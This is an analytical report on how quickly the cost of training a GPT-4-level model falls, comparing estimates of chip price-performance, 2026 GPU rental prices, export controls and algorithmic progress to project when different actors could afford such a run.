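A 2022 Epoch AI study by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu examined 470 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most often used for training) released between 2006 and 2021. They divided each GPU's peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic by its price and fitted an exponential trend. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used, and 2.95 years for the GPUs that offered the most speed per dollar in each month.

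Hobbhahn and Besiroglu recommended a doubling time of about 2.5 years and thought 2 years was too aggressive. Laboratories may have spent more on getting the best chips over time, which would make machine-learning chips appear to improve faster than the underlying hardware did. The difference between the 2.07-year and 2.46-year estimates was also not statistically significant.

This objection is also relevant to the 2.1 years, which Scharre took from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos. They had usable prices for only 33 chips. They adjusted release prices for inflation, where these existed, and spread them over two years. For chips that customers could only rent, such as Google's, they took the Google Cloud price on 3 July 2023 and assumed that 40% of it was profit. Their interval is 1.6 to 2.91 years, or a yearly factor between 1.27 and 1.54.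 It runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so it is a 90% interval, although Scharre calls it a 95% interval.

Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, estimates a slower rate, equivalent to a doubling every 2.6 years. For its series on leading data-centre chips, Epoch AI divides the price of a complete eight-chip server by eight, which better reflects what a developer has to buy.

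Epoch AI's latest estimate is faster. It divides the combined performance of the chips sold in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation after the H100.

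The 49% rate is based on only three years of data, with one change of chip generation, and it partly reflects purchases that outsiders could not have made. Epoch values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, since neither sold its chips directly in that period. The series also stops before the price rises of 2026. It is good evidence that chips were still improving in 2025, but 1.39 remains a reasonable yearly factor for a projection, perhaps a little high if Hobbhahn and Besiroglu were right about changing purchases. Over four years, the slowest of these recent rates reduces the cost by a factor of 2.9 and the fastest by a factor of 4.9, so the choice of rate changes the projected cost by less than a factor of two.

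### The separate gain from lower precision

A chip can do more operations per second when each number has fewer bits. Epoch AI found that 16-bit arithmetic on circuits built for multiplying matrices ran about 8 times as fast, on average, as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip. On the H100 it ran about 15 times as fast. Some of the speedup comes from the specialised circuits rather than the shorter numbers.

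The 2.1-year rate excludes this jump because it is based only on 32-bit speeds. Even so, a projection that starts from GPT-4 should not add an 8-fold gain, because GPT-4's estimated cost was calculated from the A100's 16-bit speed and already includes the saving.

Going from 16 bits to 8 can bring a further gain. The H100 does about 1,980 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed, so a developer who could do all of the training in 8 bits would need half the chip-hours. In practice, some steps need more precision to keep rounding errors from damaging the model. Eight-bit training makes each operation cheaper without reducing the number of operations, so it belongs under price-performance. An analyst who also counts the methods that make it work as algorithmic progress counts the same saving twice.

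Epoch AI avoids the problem in its latest series by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits. The H100 then gets the same score at 16 bits as at 8, since 990 × 16 equals 1,980 × 8. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, proposed "Huang's law", under which GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, doubling every 1.1 years. The law doesn't adjust for the number of bits. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) objects that it compares 16-bit speeds on older chips with speeds down to 4 bits on newer ones, which nearly doubles the apparent progress. Gains from using fewer bits can't go on for long either, because newer chips already go as low as 4.

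### What happened to rents

An H100 at 40% utilisation performs 1.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 14.7 million chip-hours, compared with 53 million on A100s. At $2 an hour, about the price in January 2026, the run would cost $29 million. By mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026), which raises the cost to $40 million.

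Before this rise, rents had fallen considerably. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, cites a SemiAnalysis index in which the hourly rent for an H100 fell from $6.62 in late 2023, during an earlier shortage, to $2.83 in February 2026. The index is higher than the one-year contract price because it measures a different market. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, it combines prices from large clouds, smaller providers and marketplaces with survey data.

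H100 rents rose, although most people in the industry had expected them to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis gives two main reasons: demand grew quickly, especially from AI agents that carry out long, multi-step tasks, and memory became scarce. By early 2026, contract prices for some types of memory were four to five times those of a year before. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, so some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. Prices also rose for data-centre space and for the gas turbines that supply data centres with power.

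GPU rents kept rising through the year. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites Ornn Data figures showing rents above their January levels by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 (Blackwell) and 160% for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. H100 rents were still rising in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

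Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) gives the last price below, which is an on-demand rate from Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips. On-demand customers pay more because they can leave at any time.

| Date and terms | Price per H100-hour | Cost of GPT-4's computation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023, spot-contract index | $6.62 | $98 million | IntuitionLabs |
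| October 2025, one-year contract | $1.70 | $25 million | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026, one-year contract | $2.35 | $35 million | SemiAnalysis |
| October 2026, transaction index | $2.74 | $40 million | EconoTimes |
| October 2026, median advertised price | $3.53 | $52 million | EconoTimes |
| October 2026, on demand from Nebius | $4.50 | $66 million | Asianet Newsable |

Shortly before GPT-4's release, the survey price of $1.50 per A100-hour bought about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. In October 2025, an H100 on a one-year contract gave 3.2 times as much per dollar, compared with about 2.4 times if FLOP per dollar had doubled every 2.1 years, as in the trend. A year later, at $2.74 per H100-hour, it gave only 2.0 times as much, compared with 3.4 times on the trend. Both H100 multiples would be an eighth lower if the H100 were assumed to have the same utilisation as the A100. Renters' FLOP per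 dollar therefore kept up with the trend until late 2025, then lost much of its gain over the following year.

Newer chips may not make training much cheaper for renters. Nebius charges $8.50 an hour for a B200, 1.9 times its H100 price, so a B200 saves money only if it trains more than 1.9 times as fast. SemiAnalysis says that H100s can still offer the best performance per dollar for training.

### The small buyer

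Small customers did worse than the transaction index suggests. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. Most large providers want contracts of at least a year, and some no longer rent out single servers. Meanwhile, AI laboratories kept older chips off the market by renewing their contracts on them.

List prices rose as well. IntuitionLabs found that Lambda, a provider popular with small customers, charged $3.99 per H100-hour in October 2026, up from $2.99 in 2025. Amazon's price for prepaid blocks of H100 time rose from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October. At $4.50 an hour, the university's reference budget of $1 million buys 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within the range of 2.6 to 3.9 × 10²³ that it bought on A100s in 2022. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the 2022 prices were not on-demand rates, but a university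 that pays list price in late 2026 has gained little or nothing from four years of better chips.

Laboratories could not avoid the shortage by buying chips. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation chip that a small laboratory might choose, cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and $16,000 in 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. A dollar spent on that chip in 2026 therefore bought just over half as much speed as at launch. Large companies can secure supplies through long-term agreements, but smaller ones have less bargaining power. The newspaper also cites a forecast by TrendForce, a market research firm, that memory will remain in short supply through 2027.

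Rental prices for computing fell steeply after the 2023 shortage and may do so again. A projection for 2030 can therefore reasonably keep the long-run rate of decline, but a current quote is a better guide for anyone who wants to rent in 2026 or 2027.

### How long chips can keep improving

Scharre cites a later, physics-based analysis in which Hobbhahn and Besiroglu forecast that GPUs will stop improving between 2027 and 2035, as transistors approach the size of a single silicon atom. He writes that progress might continue through packaging that joins chips more closely, chips specialised for AI, or new kinds of computing. He also cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2023) that microprocessors will not reach the fundamental limits of energy efficiency until the mid-2040s.

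Past progress partly supports these replies. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the number of transistors on a machine-learning chip doubled every 2.9 years but peak speed doubled every 2.3 years, so some of the added speed came from sources other than extra transistors. Some of those sources are running out too. Clock speeds show no significant growth, and single chips have reached the largest area that current lithography machines can print, 858 square millimetres. The speed at which chips read their memory doubles only every four years, so faster arithmetic units may spend more of their time waiting for data.

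Chips could plausibly reach a physical limit in the 2030s, but computing could still get cheaper after that, because prices can fall without better chips. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e gave 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's Blackwell-based GB300 at the end of 2025. Part of that gap is Nvidia's profit margin, which stronger competition could reduce.

Scharre models a limit on chip improvement by assuming that gains slow from 2027 and end by 2035, which has about the same result as a sudden stop in 2031. By then a dollar would buy about 20 times as much computation as in 2022. The limit changes little for a GPT-4-level model, because even the individual, who needs a 5,000-fold fall in cost, would get it before 2031 at Scharre's rates. It matters more for later frontier models, whose costs start higher and would still have a long way to fall in the 2030s.

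### Actors cut off from new chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. To estimate the greatest effect these restrictions could have, Scharre imagines an actor that gets no hardware improvements after 2020, when the A100 was released. By 2027 it would pay about ten times as much as its rivals for the same computation. It could not keep up with the frontier, but better methods alone would still cut the cost of a GPT-4-level run from $50 million in 2022 to $7 million in 2024.

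Scharre's figures for this case are slightly inconsistent. He has the restricted actor already paying double in 2022, or $100 million, and the same rate of decline from there gives $14 million in 2024. He also dates the cut-off to 2022 in his captions but to 2020 in the text. For GPT-4, the lower starting cost of $50 million is more accurate, because OpenAI trained the model on A100s and an actor with the same chips at the same price would have paid the same amount. Without chip gains, the cost halves every 8.4 months instead of every 6.3, so any given fall in cost takes a third longer. A 50-fold fall, for example, takes about four years instead of three.

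The case also assumes that export controls work perfectly, that better methods remain available to everyone, and that the actor can make up for old chips by using more of them. Scharre admits that the last assumption ignores serious engineering problems.

The controls did not work perfectly. Scharre reports that Chinese firms bought about 100,000 A800s and H800s, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections between chips, before the October 2023 rules banned them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s for a reported computing cost of under $6 million. This is close to Scharre's $7 million but does not confirm his case, because the H800 was newer than any chip his restricted actor could have had.

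Nvidia then sold China the H20, which it designed to comply with the new rules. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $18 billion on H20s from the start of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. Per dollar, the H20 gave about a third of the H100's peak performance and half of the A100's. Chinese laboratories that relied on it were therefore worse off than Scharre's restricted actor, at least for training, where peak arithmetic speed matters most. At his rate of improvement in methods, doubling the cost adds a further 8.4 months of delay.

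Other Chinese customers could rent H100s. In September 2026 SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese market report, gave 85,000 yuan a month as the highest rent for an H100 machine in the Yangtze River Delta. If the machine holds eight chips, as is usual, that is roughly $2 per chip-hour, less than the American transaction price a few weeks later. The report contains only a few quotes, all for small quantities. One buyer wanted no more than ten H200 machines, which would usually hold eighty chips, and eighty H100s would need about 21 years for GPT-4's computation. The report shows that controlled chips were available in China at ordinary prices, but not whether a laboratory could assemble thousands of them.

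Chinese laboratories have given stronger support to the assumption about methods. DeepSeek developed and published several of its own, so it did not depend only on methods that leaked from American companies. By early 2026, SemiAnalysis counted the popularity of the Chinese open-weight models GLM and Kimi K2.5 among the causes of the worldwide chip shortage. These laboratories also had chips newer than the A100, so their success cannot be credited to better methods alone. Still, it suggests that export controls will delay a GPT-4-level model by less than in Scharre's worst case, as long as efficient methods keep spreading.

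## Estimating how fast the computation needed falls

Scharre assumes that better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every 8.4 months. Published estimates of this rate range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Over four years, the computation needed would fall about 6-fold at the lowest rate and about 13 million-fold at the highest. Recent estimates for chips differ by less than a factor of two over the same period, so the year in which an actor can afford to train a past frontier model depends more on this rate than on any other input.

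Some researchers report a yearly factor *r* and others a halving time. The conversion is

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *r*

A factor of 3 a year therefore means a halving every 7.6 months, and a factor of 10 a halving every 3.6 months.

Researchers estimate the rate by matching or by fitting. In matching, they find models from different dates that reach the same score and compare how much computation was used to train each one. This requires few assumptions, but not many models have both the same score and a known amount of training computation, so one or two unusual models can determine the result. In fitting, they choose an equation in which performance depends on both computation and date, and adjust it until it describes many models. This uses more of the data, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the equation is wrong.

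### Image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, matched image classifiers on ImageNet. Their target was the score of AlexNet, the 2012 program that started the wave of interest in neural networks, which had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of photographs. The two OpenAI researchers trained later designs from scratch, mostly with existing open-source code, and stopped the count as soon as a design equalled AlexNet:

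training compute = FLOP per photograph × photographs per pass × passes needed

EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs than AlexNet and half as many FLOP per pass. The computation needed therefore fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months.

Even this fairly clean measurement depends on small choices. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold and the halving time about 18 months. A smoother schedule for adjusting the parameters often raised the measured efficiency of the later designs by a factor of two to four, though it hardly changed their final accuracy. Hernandez and Brown also found faster gains in translation and in the games Go and Dota, so they were unsure how far the ImageNet rate applied elsewhere.

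In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted an equation to ImageNet results to separate the effects of computation, data and methods. They estimated that the computation needed halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. That interval includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months, so the two results are compatible. But halving every nine months would have meant a gain of about 650-fold over the seven years in which Hernandez and Brown measured 44-fold.

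### Language models up to 2023

Scharre's 8.4 months is the median estimate of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use 231 of them. The measure was each model's error in predicting text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, two test collections that researchers had used for years. They started from a known scaling law:

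*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the error, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of word fragments in the training data. *E* is the error that remains however large the model and its data become, and the other letters are constants. To account for better methods, Ho and colleagues replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the date. A model from 2022 therefore counts as larger, and as trained on more data, than an older model with the same *N* and *D*.

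Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so the two gains multiply. If *T*ₙ and *T*ᴅ are the times in which effective parameters and effective data double, effective computation doubles in

*T* = 1 ÷ (1/*T*ₙ + 1/*T*ᴅ)

If each doubled every 16 months, effective computation would double every 8 months. Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of the equation on models they had left out of the fit, and chose one that predicted those models well. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months, which means the computation needed fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where some of the researchers work, said the calculations gave no sign that progress in methods was speeding up or slowing down. The transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, gave as much improvement as almost two years of average progress.

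The estimate leaves out post-training, in which developers teach a model that has learned to predict text to follow instructions or reason in steps. It is also based only on how well models predict ordinary text, whereas a GPT-4-level model must also do well on mathematics and coding tests. Both omissions probably make the estimated rate too low for this report's purpose.

A third problem could make the estimate too high. The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at a given date, but some are well ahead. If the developers with the most computation also have the best methods, it is hard to separate the effects of the two on their models by fitting the equation. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, cites an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that true growth could be up to nine times slower than the study found. Ho calls the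 argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Using updated data, the review also widens the study's interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is poorly suited to comparing models over long periods, because the best models soon score close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks. Its equation gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty, and predicts a score of 50% when the two are equal. Fitting the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models gave a *C* of 1.60 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting.

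They then related capability to training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

The slope *k* is how much capability a developer gains from extra computation with unchanged methods, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared large and small models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in one generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

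e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This is about twice the 2024 estimate, but the slope comes from only twelve models. The first two Llama generations give factors of 5 and 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Across all three, the confidence intervals extend from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they estimated the slope from every model with a compute estimate, the yearly factor fell to 2.7 or 3.5, depending on whether they followed the most capable models or the most efficient ones. This version uses far more data, but it probably understates the gain from methods, because newer models tend to use both more computation and better methods.

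As a check, they also compared models of similar capability directly, by dividing the capability scale into overlapping bands and tracking the least computation that any model in each band had needed. The median reduction was 10-fold a year, but individual bands ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold. The estimate depends heavily on where a band is drawn. Near GPT-4's score, the band from 1.4 to 1.7 gives a 10-fold reduction a year, while the band from 1.3 to 1.6 gives 300-fold.

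Another estimate comes from the length of task that a model can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long skilled people need for the tasks that a model finishes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates from these data that the computation needed falls by a factor of about 3.5 a year. This estimate has the advantage of including post-training, but its weakness is again the slope, which comes from two families of models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

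### The dispute over catch-up progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to match an existing capability. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on text written by a stronger model. The affordability year depends on catch-up progress because GPT-4's capability will no longer be at the frontier by then.

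*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the main estimates. Its author, Aaron Scher, works on the technical governance of AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He took training compute from Epoch's database and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index, from 5 to 65 in steps of 5, he listed the models that reached it and kept those trained with less computation than any earlier model on the list. He then fitted a line to these models' training compute over time, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The slope of the line is the rate of catch-up progress for that threshold.

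The slopes varied enormously. The computation needed fell by a factor of 2 a year for a score of 50, and by a factor of 30,000 for a score of 45. Scher averaged the slopes, weighting each threshold by how much he trusted it, and got a 57-fold fall a year, which the title rounds to 60. The median slope was 16-fold a year. The corresponding halving times are 2 and 2.9 months. After considering other evidence, he expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

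GPT-4 scores 21.5 on this index, so the relevant threshold is 20. Fifty-one models reached it between March 2023 and July 2025, and eight of them set records. The fitted rate is 8.6-fold a year, well below both headline figures and close to the 10-fold rate for the more consistent band in the *Rosetta Stone* data. Even this rate may be too high, because the index includes recent benchmarks, such as tests of using software tools, that nobody was training models for when OpenAI built GPT-4.

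Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, disputed the method. He argued that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were driving the result, because their developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of computation. If such a model is the first to reach a threshold, any ordinary competitor that follows looks like a breakthrough in efficiency. In Scher's data, Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the computation or so, though methods had not become ten times more efficient in that week.

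Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but he preferred the median because removing what was in effect one model had changed the average considerably. The evidence supports Scher on this point, at least for the median.

Shah also took the spread of the slopes as a sign that the method was unreliable, since it seemed very sensitive to choices that should not matter. Scher replied that the spread made any one number doubtful, but even most of the low results were above the threefold rate he had believed before. Shah agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up progress, but thought the true rate was below Scher's because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and test questions leak into training data over time. Scher accepted both as limitations, but neither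 he nor Shah estimated how large the effect was.

Scher and Shah disagreed more about reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Scher regarded reasoning training as another improvement in methods, like the transformer. Shah objected that a reasoning model saves computation in training partly by using more of it for every answer, so training compute no longer measures all the computation the capability requires. Scher's own example supports Shah's point. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 11 times less training compute than Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier, and beat it on the benchmarks, but it wrote about seven times as much text to do so. Scher's treatment is still the right one here, because the affordability year depends only on the training run.

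Scher and Shah ended up with similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later, the model that reached 65 with the least computation would need about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold fall from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. He added that this target would probably overstate real catch-up progress, for the reasons he had given.

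### Gains that appear only in large runs

All of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with *Meek Models*, tested this by training small language models with and without well-known improvements. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the computation. Together, including the switch to the transformer, they cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

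Gundlach and colleagues also compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design, over a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. When they extended the two curves to the budgets of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, the advantage grew to 352-fold for early transformers. Developers gained a further factor of 3.7 when they learned to balance parameters against data properly, and that gain also increases with scale. In total, the researchers account for a 3,360-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the switch to transformers and the better balance of parameters and data. In small runs, the total gain over the same period was less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

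The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves are extrapolated across roughly five orders of magnitude. (Epoch discusses an earlier version of the paper, which gave a gain of over 20,000-fold at a somewhat larger scale.) A slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the total considerably. But the measured part of the curves does show the advantage growing with scale, which casts doubt on using a single rate for runs of all sizes.

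Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion from a literature review and a small experiment. Three improvements that help at any size together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold in a 165-million-parameter model, compared with 10- to 50-fold for the transformer at large scale. Some of the 3.5-fold gain may not be a saving in FLOP, because one of the three improvements, FlashAttention, mainly increases chip utilisation.

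Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a new method saves a factor of ten in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP but only a factor of three in a run of 10²³. A frontier developer gets the tenfold saving. But if earlier improvements have already brought the GPT-4-level run down to 10²³ FLOP, whoever trains such a model gets only the threefold one. Methods of this kind save less as the run shrinks. This may matter little to a mid-size firm, which needs only a modest reduction. An individual has to wait until the run is very small, so the last part of the wait could be much slower than the first. The *Rosetta Stone* paper by Ho and colleagues raises the same possibility but includes too few models to test it.

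The historical rate also calls for caution because GPT-4 is itself a transformer. The largest gain of the past decade, the switch to transformers, is already included in its 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cannot reduce that number again. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers, a type GPT-4 reportedly also was. The efficiency of the series seems to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it is always twice that of an ordinary transformer. An analyst who applies the 2012–2023 rate to GPT-4 is therefore assuming that new discoveries will reduce the computation needed as quickly as the old ones did.

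### Better data

Some of the fall in the computation needed has come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. They tested the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. In runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the computation needed 12-fold compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Together, data and recipes improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

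This is the lowest recent estimate, and several features of the experiment push it down. Patel and Han kept the same method of splitting text into fragments throughout, used no synthetic data (text that another model has written) and did no post-training. Their runs were also so small that even the individual's $10,000 would have bought about 300 times as much computation in 2022, so 1.57 is more of a lower bound than a forecast for any of the actors here. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, since a large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text without harm. If so, small actors benefit more than large ones from better data, although they benefit less from better model design.

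Epoch AI's review likewise concludes that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be progress in data. It draws on Beren Millidge's *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, which argues that the usual term is misleading because it covers every improvement that computation doesn't explain. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter their text heavily, generate more of it with other models, and buy the rest from specialist companies such as Surge AI, which had revenue of over $1 billion. The review compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency had improved by a factor of 10 a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have to be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and the differences in design seem much too small to explain that.

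The largest savings come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of BERT, a language model from Google, for 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Excluding it is reasonable for a newcomer who can use somebody else's large model, so distillation helps others catch up but does little for the leaders. Ho is not convinced that data explains all of the progress, though. Some studies tried to leave out distilled models and still found very fast progress.

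If data accounts for much of the gain, the FLOP count can fall faster than the cost of the whole project. A university can download a well-filtered public dataset for free, but not the examples that a leading laboratory has paid experts to write. The $50 million starting cost excludes all spending on data.

### A slow, a middle and a fast rate

The intervals in this table are 95% intervals, except for the 80% intervals from MIRI and Epoch AI and the range of one standard deviation from Patel and Han.

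| Estimate | Models compared | Yearly factor | Halving time | Interval (yearly factor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 16 months | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | 2.5 | 9 months | 1.4–8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 8.4 months | 1.8–5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models, 38 benchmarks | 6 | 4.6 months | 1–50 |
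| Whitfill and colleagues | Language models, length of task | 3.5 | 6.6 months | 2–40 |
| MIRI, author's forecast | Language models, catch-up | 20 | 2.8 months | 2–200 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments, extended to 2023 budgets | 2.1 | 11 months | Not given |
| Patel and Han | Experiments at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57 | 18 months | 1.49–1.65 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training, including post-training | 10 | 3.6 months | 2–50 |

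A reasonable slow estimate is that the computation needed falls by a factor of 2 a year. This is close to the result of Gundlach and colleagues and equals the lower end of the intervals that Scher and Ho each give for their best guesses. It suits an actor who trains from scratch on public data, without the methods that leading companies keep secret. It is also the safer assumption for the last years before an individual can afford the training run, when the run has become small.

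A factor of 3 a year has the broadest support as the middle rate. It is close to the 2024 estimate, the result from METR's task lengths, and the result from the *Rosetta Stone* variant that used the most models. It also fits a separate comparison in Epoch AI's review. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 and does far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Combined with the gain from chips, a factor of 3 lowers the cost about 4.2-fold a year, close to the fourfold fall that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has claimed. The choice of 3 is somewhat cautious, since most of the evidence on catch-up progress since 2023 points to a faster rate, but benchmark tuning and odd starting models affect that evidence most.

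The fast rate is a factor of 10 a year, which is Ho's best guess and near the matched results for models around GPT-4's level. It fits an actor who can learn from stronger models and who accepts benchmark scores at face value. Scher's factor of 20 is hard to defend over a longer period. Applied from 2022, it would mean that a GPT-4-level run in 2026 needs 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a fifteenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-2. Even the factor of 10 gives 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, the same as GPT-2. The middle rate gives 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP and the slow rate 1.3 × 10²⁴.

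## Calculating the year for each class of actor

A short formula gives the number of years until an actor can afford to train the model, based on the starting cost, the actor's budget and the yearly cost factor.

### The formula

Suppose that each year price-performance rises by a factor *h* and better methods divide the computation needed by a factor *a*. The yearly cost factor is then

*r* = *h* × *a*

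A run that cost *C* dollars at the start costs *C* ÷ *r*ᵗ after *t* years. Setting this equal to the budget *B* and solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln(*C* ÷ *B*) ÷ ln *r*

The affordability year is the date of the starting cost plus *t*. A university with $1 million, for example, must wait for the cost to fall 50-fold from $50 million. If the cost falls by a factor of 3.74 a year, *t* is ln 50 ÷ ln 3.74, or just under three years. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in about the middle of 2022, so the university can afford the same run in about the middle of 2025.

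Counting in tenfold steps makes the formula easier to use. Scharre lists how long each trend takes to produce a tenfold gain: 6.98 years for chips and 2.33 years for methods. Together they take

1 ÷ (1/6.98 + 1/2.33) ≈ 1.75 years

At these rates, every extra zero in the ratio of cost to budget adds 21 months to the wait.

### Scharre's projection for GPT-4

Scharre's two rates are *h* = 1.39 and *a* = 2.69, so *r* is 3.74. Dividing $50 million by 3.74 twice gives $3.6 million in 2024, which he rounds to $4 million. Dividing twice more gives $250,000 in 2026.

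He also writes that the cost of any given capability falls "roughly by a factor of 1,000" within five years. At his own rates the factor is about 735, and a thousandfold fall takes five years and three months. The rounding is harmless, but the phrase is easy to misapply. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge dissertation, uses it to argue that by 2029 training a model equal to the state of the art of 2024 will cost about as much as a family car. That price fits GPT-4, which cost $50 million at 2022 prices and would cost $50,000 in late 2027. Scharre puts a frontier run in 2024 at about $280 million, which at his rates would fall only to $380,000 in five years.

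Scharre's projection also has an error range, which he derives from the ranges of the two rates. He combines them with the usual rule for independent errors:

σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Applying the rule to the yearly growth rates on a logarithmic scale gives a yearly cost factor between 2.6 and 6.7. Nearly all of this range comes from the uncertainty about methods, since fixing the chip rate at 1.39 would leave the rounded range unchanged.

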